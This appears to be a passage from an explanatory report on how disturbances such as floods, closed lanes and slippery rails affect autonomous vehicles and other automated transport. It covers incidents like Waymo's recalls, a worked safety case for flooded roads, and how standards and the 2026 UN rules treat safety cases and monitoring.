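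The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway-patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, The Straits Times). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other cities too.

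On 21 November, Sinkewicz (2026) reported the new recall over closed lanes and the one over hand signals in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed. At the end of November it had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, which affected 4,488 cars according to Rivers.

The spring filing lists 13 events over 38 days, and the autumn recall lists 11 over 40, which suggests very little improvement. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, neither count comes with freeway mileage, and the spring filing also mentions unspecified "other events". Still, the software remedy did not solve the problem, and the DMV reached the same conclusion.

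The 13 spring events happened on three dates, so several cars may have met the same closure. If they did, fewer than 13 different situations went wrong, and a test drive past one badly handled closure could have revealed the fault before seven cars reached it.

### Which part failed?

Waymo's cars combine learned networks with maps, programmed rules and remote staff, so an outsider can't tell from the two recall reports whether the recalls are evidence about learned control. Both reports leave the field for the cause of the defect blank. The construction-zone report describes what went wrong, but a failure to recognise cones could come from a network trained on too few night-time closures or from a map that nobody had updated, and wrong priorities could come from training or from a number that an engineer had set.

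Waymo uses a separate layer to check planned trajectories. If that layer was running on these cars, it either approved a path through a line of cones or relied on the same mistaken picture of the road as the planner. In the second case, it was not an independent check on errors in that picture.

The record is also one-sided. Waymo writes the chronologies in its recall reports and decides which successes to count. It publishes the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but the recall reports don't include how many flooded lanes or closures the cars avoided. Bystanders' videos fill some of the gaps, mostly on busy streets in daylight. The events are real, but how often they occur per encounter is unknown, and operators who attract less attention may have had similar ones.

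### Other operators and driver assistance

The most serious comparable case involved Cruise, then owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's designers had not foreseen this situation. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and carried out its usual fallback, pulling over as designed and dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response, and California suspended the company's driverless permits.

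At least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in spring 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Semafor gives no cause, and a software or network fault would be as likely as an outside disturbance.

Driver-assistance systems rely on the driver to take over when they fail. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the company's Full Self-Driving system was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency investigated whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond properly. Opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect, and a crash rate cannot be calculated from the four crashes without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

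### Drones, ships and trains

Accident investigators usually publish more about aircraft, ships and trains than car makers do about their software, but most of the controllers in the accidents investigated were conventional. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during test flights in light rain in Oregon. Records of the US National Transportation Safety Board show that faulty lidar readings caused the software to register a landing and cut the motors in mid-air. An earlier model had switches that confirmed contact with the ground, and a second source of evidence like this might have helped more than any improvement in flight control.

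Wind caused the loss of Facebook's Aquila, a large solar-powered drone, on its first flight in 2016. Investigators found that a gust lifted the aircraft above its landing path. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, as designed, although controlling airspeed was more important. The aircraft then exceeded its airspeed limit, and part of the wing failed.

The clearest accident at sea is that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which lost its satellite signal in 1995 when its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot accepted these estimates for about 34 hours while wind and current carried the ship sideways, and it ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course. Like the lane-keeping car whose camera is 30 centimetres out, the autopilot steered accurately by a wrong position. In 2008 the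 lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland deliberately jammed GPS around one of their own ships, the *Pole Star*. Several bridge systems failed together because they all relied on the same signal, and some receivers gave false positions instead of none.

On 31 October 2021, a train at Salisbury slid past a red signal into the side of another train. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that leaf contamination had made the rails very slippery, the driver had not braked early enough for the conditions, and the train's braking systems could not make up for the lost grip. Three years later, a passenger died when two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales, again with poor grip. Investigators found that the hoses that spread sand for extra grip were blocked at the front of one train, so it had lost this backup before it reached the slippery rails.

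### Human drivers in the same conditions

People also drive into floods. The CDC, the American public-health agency, attributes more than half of the country's flood drownings to vehicles driven into dangerous water. In June 2025, ten months before Waymo's accident, a flash flood in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them after the water swept their vehicles off a road. Waymo's car was empty, and the company then suspended its service, taking all its cars in the city off the road at once, which no authority can do with human drivers.

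People did better in other floods. Witnesses in Austin, cited by Traffic Technology Today, saw human drivers pass without difficulty in the lane next to the stalled Waymo. Those drivers may have been in shallower water, and nobody counted the drivers who had already turned back. A fair comparison would need to include how many human-driven and automated cars reached the same flooded section and what each did there. Police reports don't contain this information because drivers who stop at the edge and turn round leave no record.

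## How disturbance models enter safety cases and approval

A company that wants to run driverless cars in a city with flash floods has to explain beforehand, in its safety case, why the cars will stay out of deep water. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposes that companies send the regulator a report that defines the vehicle and its operation, analyses the hazards, gives test results and describes how the company manages safety.

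### A safety case for flooded roads

Suppose a company plans to run 1,000 cars like the one in the earlier flood calculation, which weighs 2.2 tonnes and has 17 centimetres of ground clearance. The top claim in its safety case is that floodwater will stall or carry away at most one car a year, and that cars that stop for water will not block a lane for more than five minutes.

The company assumes a car can safely drive through standing water up to 10 centimetres deep at 20 km/h or less. The car must stop before deeper water, and before moving water of any depth. The car's underside is 7 centimetres above the depth limit, and this margin has to cover errors in the estimated depth and the wave the car pushes ahead of it.

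The safe approach speed depends on how far away the car can detect the water, which the company claims is 30 metres. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a half-second reaction time, a car travelling at 45 km/h stops in 26 metres. The software therefore limits cars to 45 km/h in rain on every road that could flood.

The software estimates the depth of muddy water from a map of road heights made in dry weather. Because standing water is level, if the map puts the road at the water's edge 12.40 metres above sea level and the bottom of the dip at 12.05, the water is 35 centimetres deep. On a 3% slope, misplacing the edge by 1 metre changes this estimate by 3 centimetres. A map error of 3 centimetres in the same direction makes the total error 6 centimetres and leaves only 1 centimetre for the wave, so the company would need a better map or a lower depth limit.

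The company also keeps its cars off flood-prone roads whenever forecasters issue a warning. Suppose the cars would otherwise meet impassable water 500 times a year, and this rule prevents 90% of those encounters. If the cars enter the water in 2% of the remaining 50, the fleet loses one car a year, which the top claim allows. About 150 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2%.

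But the trials must resemble the 50 encounters that the weather rule fails to prevent, and those may be the hardest to handle. If a water main bursts on a dry night, there is no warning and the 45 km/h limit for rain does not apply. A car at 64 km/h stops in 29 metres on a dry approach, but needs about 50 metres if water has already run down the road. If the cars enter the water in 10% of these encounters instead of 2%, the fleet loses five cars a year.

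In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. The table gives one defeater for each part of the argument, with a measurement that would reveal the problem in service.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Measure in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather rule prevents 90% of encounters | past floods compared with the warnings issued | burst mains and blocked drains | share of floods on roads the rule left open |
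| The car detects water at 30 m | track tests by day and night, with clear and muddy water | still water at night looks like wet asphalt | distance at first detection |
| The depth estimate is accurate enough | surveyed dips, flooded to known depths | the flood has washed away part of the road | estimated depth against gauges and watermarks |
| The car stops within 30 m | braking tests on wet and muddy roads | mud lowers friction below about 0.34 | friction during hard braking in rain |
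| Stopped cars clear the lane within five minutes | simulation of the whole fleet and its remote staff | many cars reach the same flood together | minutes of blocked lane per storm |

Each measure needs a threshold that the company sets in advance. If the weather rule covers 90% of floods, it has only about a 4% chance of missing five or more out of 20. The company could commit to suspending the service and revising the rule if it missed that many. Otherwise, the company could explain away each missed flood as bad luck.

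### Five places for a disturbance model

The friction figure of 0.4 is relevant to five parts of this safety case. In the hazard analysis, engineers identify sliding into a flood as a danger and ask how slippery the approach could be. The operational design domain (ODD) allows driving in heavy rain only where friction is at least 0.4. The requirements for a 45 km/h speed limit and a 30-metre detection range follow from that figure. Tests have to include braking at a friction of 0.4, and monitoring has to detect whether real roads are more slippery.

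Monitoring may show that friction on muddy approaches is sometimes 0.3, at which a car that detects water 30 metres away would enter it at about 15 km/h. In the calculation, lowering the speed limit to 42 km/h lets the car stop before the water. The company also has to revise the ODD and repeat the braking tests, because the existing tests did not cover a friction of 0.3. Different teams often own these documents, so one may still contain the old figure after another has changed.

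Some of the assumptions describe the car and others describe the city. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes separate approvals for the vehicle type and for its deployment in a particular environment, followed by monitoring that tests the assumptions in the safety case. A single vehicle approval could cover the 30-metre detection range for all cities. The 90% figure for the weather rule depends on local drains, creeks and forecasts, so the company would have to justify it again wherever it expands.

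### What the standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part of the car has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for functional insufficiencies in the specification, such as having no rule for moving water, or in performance, such as a camera that detects muddy water too late. A triggering condition, such as a flooded dip on an unlit road, is a circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

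The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A 5-centimetre puddle at low speed is known and safe. Deep water in a mapped dip is known and hazardous, so the developer changes the design and tests the change. Shallow water over a collapsed road is also hazardous, but stays unknown until somebody at the company thinks of it or encounters it. The fourth area contains unknown scenarios that the car would handle safely.

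Developers have to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can count the known ones, but they have to search for the unknown ones, for example with long road trials and randomised simulation. If a search finds few new hazards, few may remain, or the search may keep covering the same conditions.

Many unmodelled disturbances are already well known to people. In April 2026, a flood carried a Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio, where people had long known that creeks flood. The car detected the water but did not stop, which under ISO 21448 points to an insufficient response to a known hazard. A wider search for unknown scenarios would therefore not have been the main remedy.

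UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify omitting, which makes it harder to forget floods. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, like those in the last column of the table. UL 4600 sets no maximum water depth and no pass mark for driving. A company could follow its procedure and still choose a poor depth limit, although the assessor should question the evidence.

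ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO's vehicle-safety standards to components that use AI and covers their whole life cycle, from safety requirements and training data to monitoring in service. For the flood detector, the 30-metre claim has to become a requirement on the neural network, such as a maximum miss rate for each kind of light and surface. An overall miss rate can hide how little evidence there is for one of these conditions. If only 100 of 10,000 test images show moving water at night, and the network finds the water in all 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate in those conditions is still 3%. The limit is higher if many of the images come from the same flood.

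The University of York publishes two free methods, with templates, for building such arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component in six stages: its scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole vehicle. If those requirements omit water currents, the component can meet them all and still be unsafe in a current.

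SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system and its environment. Engineers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and derive requirements for the design. Of the eight stages, the one on operation outside that context matters most for unmodelled disturbances, because it requires a plan for when the operating assumptions have failed. In the flood example, the company would have to show how a car recognises that the water exceeds its limits, what it does next, and whether it can still do so with wet brakes or a weak phone signal.

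### The United Nations rules of June 2026

None of these documents is a government approval. The closest thing to worldwide approval rules is a pair of texts that WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation, approved on 24 June 2026. Their technical content is largely the same. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Parties to a different agreement, including the United States, incorporate Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law.

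According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), both texts require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests. They contain few numerical tests for disturbance models. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A manufacturer would therefore propose its own water-depth limit, and the authority would judge the argument for it.

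*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also describes the safety case as central to the regulatory system. The flexibility of safety cases suits disturbances that vary from place to place. But it also requires regulators who can tell a good flood model from a bad one, which is harder than checking a braking distance.

The general safety standard is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the official guidance, would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. One manufacturer might compare its cars with a model of a driver who turns back at every flooded road. Another might use accident statistics, which include people who drove into the water. Both could claim to meet the same standard while setting very different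 limits on the depth of water their cars may enter.

The safety case has to include the ODD, but listing the ODD's conditions separately can mislead. Researchers at WMG, part of the University of Warwick, proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) to make clear that the values of different conditions can depend on each other. For example, an ODD might allow heavy rain and a speed of 65 km/h, but a car that could detect water at only 30 metres could not safely drive at that speed in heavy rain.

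The UN texts call the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition", while other documents call it a "minimal risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. If that person fails to respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself. GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, was still amending the fallback provisions in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

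Work on fallback has continued since the vote. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks regulatory documents, reports that in October the United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and does not receive it. Ten months earlier, cars waiting at dark junctions in San Francisco had shown the need for such a rule.

Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the criteria as strict. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that the January draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff but gave no clear benchmark for sufficient validation. When simulating floods, a qualified team can still model water that looks right but exerts no force on the car, and without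 a benchmark, a regulator has to decide case by case how closely the simulated forces must match measured ones.

After deployment, manufacturers have to report serious events promptly and other results periodically. The January draft counted an event as critical if, among other things, someone needed medical attention or the vehicle needed towing. The Alliance wanted narrower thresholds, because minor sensor damage can make an automated car undrivable. A car that stalled in a flood would meet the towing threshold. But a car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove off might not meet any threshold, even though the incident would disprove a claim in the safety case.

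How authorities define unreasonable risk could create another gap. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance that counts a performance problem as an unreasonable safety risk only if it poses one within the declared ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This spares manufacturers from reporting every minor limitation. But if the ODD excludes water deeper than 10 centimetres, a manufacturer might argue that a car in 60 centimetres of water was outside it. The wording covers floods only if authorities treat a failure to detect the ODD boundary as a failure inside the ODD.

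The texts also have gaps. A British review of Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, found requirements without matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. In those places an authority may not know what to check.

### Learning after approval

A company that retrains its flood detector after each storm soon has a different controller from the one the authority assessed. WP.29's non-binding *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024) recommends that software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification. A car that changed its own braking or depth limits while driving would be hard to reconcile with that advice. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the two 2026 rules list no separate limit on learning in service.

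The word "significantly" is hard to apply. Raising the depth limit from 10 centimetres to 15 clearly changes a certified function. Retraining the detector on new flood images may change millions of the network's parameters without changing its stated function, and may make the detector worse on snow. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through an audited management system that covers data, training, testing and changes, partly to avoid new approval for every model update. A company could then correct a flood problem quickly, but finding out whether the update made the detector worse in other conditions would depend on the company's own tests.

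Japan told the drafting group in October that the decisions of end-to-end systems are hard to inspect, reproduce or trace after an accident, and proposed identifying the issues before considering any amendments. If a modular car enters a flood, investigators can check separately whether it detected the water, estimated the depth correctly and planned to stop. An end-to-end model may not produce these intermediate results, so the company would have to support the claims in the table with tests of the whole car.

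### Entry into force and the November guidance

The legal notice for Regulation No. 185 gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, the regulation enters into force on its adoption, at about the end of January 2027. This is later than UN News reported in June, when it said the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month.

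By contrast, once WP.29 establishes the global regulation, each party should start a national process to adopt all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A party that decides it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written explanation.

On 13 November 2026 GRVA submitted a guidance and interpretation document for both sets of rules, in time for WP.29's session of 16–20 November. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the document explains what evidence manufacturers should supply and is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently. It covers driving in normal, critical and failure situations, test methods, the structure of the safety case and monitoring. This guidance may matter more than the regulation to an applicant making an argument about floods, because it describes how an authority is likely to examine the ODD and the evidence.

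The European Commission is also studying safety performance indicators for such monitoring. In American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the gap to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were paired at random, this measure ranked the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. Such an indicator would not warn of a flood, where there may be no vehicle ahead. Indicators for rare disturbances have to come from the assumptions in the safety case, because crash data contain too few examples.

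### Europe, Britain and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Like the UN texts, the regulation as adopted in 2022 combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests, checks on simulation and reporting in service. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the death rate used earlier for human driving in the United States works out to about 2.7 per 10 million hours.

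With such a limit, a regulator can calculate how much of the permitted risk would come from floods. If the 1,000 cars each drive 20 hours a day, they accumulate 7.3 million hours a year, for which the limit allows 0.73 deaths from all causes. Suppose one in 20 entries into deep water kills someone. One entry a year then uses 7% of the allowance, and the five entries in the pessimistic calculation use 34%. These percentages depend directly on the assumed number of floods, so the regulator still needs to examine the disturbance model.

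Britain plans three layers of regulation under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024: type approval, authorisation to drive without a human, and regulation in use. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes holding the vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, partly to match the UN rules. The Department argues that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk. Participants in its public workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and tended to describe good driving by behaviour rather than accident rates. Behaviour may also be the better benchmark for floods, because a rule to turn back at floodwater is easy to specify and nobody knows how many human drivers turn back.

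In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves driving software before use. States can require permits, as California does, and NHTSA acts mainly through incident reports, investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* seeks to extend those reports with modifications. The agency has also opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, due to run until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders, which closely match the problems in Waymo's record.

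American manufacturers therefore choose their own disturbance assumptions and need not publish them. The Alliance supported the global regulation but warned that its safety-case requirements fit poorly with self-certification, because federal standards must be objective and measurable. It also argued that manufacturers already have a strong reason to define the ODD precisely, since a loose definition requires more validation. That incentive is weaker when nobody outside the company checks how much validation it has done.

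The Alliance argued more convincingly against a provision that automated driving must not cause collisions, pointing out that obscured sensors, extreme events and the physics of braking make some collisions unavoidable. An absolute rule gives manufacturers little guidance on how much water or how slippery a road to plan for, whereas a limit on unreasonable risk at least requires an estimate of the risk.

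### Aircraft, ships and trains

Aviation regulators supply part of the disturbance model. Their rules set the minimum gust that designers of large aeroplanes must use, and a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For learned functions, applicants choose more of the model. The 2024 guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, covers machine learning that assists a crew or works with it, in models that stay fixed after training. Applicants have to define each model's operating conditions and show that its data represent them fully. For a camera that helps with landing, they would have to decide how much rain and glare to include, because regulators prescribe no standard amount of either.

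The International Maritime Organization was due to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and plans to bring a mandatory one into effect in 2032. Drafts of the code require an operational envelope for each ship and fallback states for conditions outside it. Waves and wind suit this approach because ships already have limits for them. The envelope also has to include the loss of satellite navigation and shore links, which may fail in the same storm.

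Railways usually separate driving from protection, much as Simplex separates a learned controller from its backup. A conventional protection system can stop a train that a learned controller handles badly, so the safety case need not rest entirely on the learned controller. But the protection system relies on an assumption about braking that leaf film can invalidate, whether or not the controller is learned. European law requires an independent body to assess significant changes. Applicants may rely on accepted codes of practice, comparison with a similar system or an explicit estimate of risk. Learned train driving has few codes or precedents, so an applicant would depend heavily on the risk estimate, and therefore on the rail adhesion figures used in it.

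### Disturbances that nobody listed

All these approaches are open to the objection that a safety case makes claims only about the conditions its writers described. It contains no claim, evidence or test for an unlisted disturbance, so the argument can be complete on paper while the car remains unsafe. In 2020, Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues described the underlying problem as a semantic gap, the difference between what people expect of a system and what its specification states. They traced it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, the 10-centimetre rule captures only part of what a person understands by "stay out of dangerous water".

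A conservative ODD can cover some causes that nobody has listed, if the company defines it by physical effects. A ban on driving in tropical storms misses floods from burst mains, high tides and blocked drains, whereas a ban on driving into water of unknown depth applies whatever the cause. The broader ban makes the car stop more often, sometimes in front of harmless puddles. It also fails if the car does not recognise the water, or if the danger is something other than depth, such as a live electric cable.

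Monitoring can show how often the list proves incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If a fleet has met 200 floods and six of them were each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 6/200, or 3%. The estimate assumes that future floods will resemble past ones, so it would not hold if the fleet moved to a city with tidal flooding. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides floods into kinds.

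Staged deployment limits the damage while the list of known disturbances is still incomplete. If a fault affects every car in the same flood, a pilot with 50 cars exposes far fewer people than a fleet of 5,000. But developers often set the stages by months or miles. If serious floods happen once in five years on average, a six-month pilot has only about a 10% chance of including one. A better condition for expansion would be handling a set number of storms well, together with deliberate tests in water, although waiting for storms could delay a company in a dry city for years.

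Independent assessors help most if they look for hazards before reading the company's list. Suppose the company lists 40 hazards and the assessor separately lists 30, including 24 of the company's. If the two searches were independent, the total number of hazards would be about 40 × 30/24 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four hazards are probably missing from both. If both teams started from the same catalogue, the overlap would be larger and the estimate too low.

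Assessors also need access to the training data and test failures to tell which floods the controller has never encountered. That access may become harder to get if driving systems are approved separately from the cars they go into. Britain has raised this possibility, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but the British paper warns that suppliers might then withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the flood example, the safe speed depends on the detector's range, the car's underbody height and its wet braking distance. The supplier might know the first, while only the car maker knows the other two.
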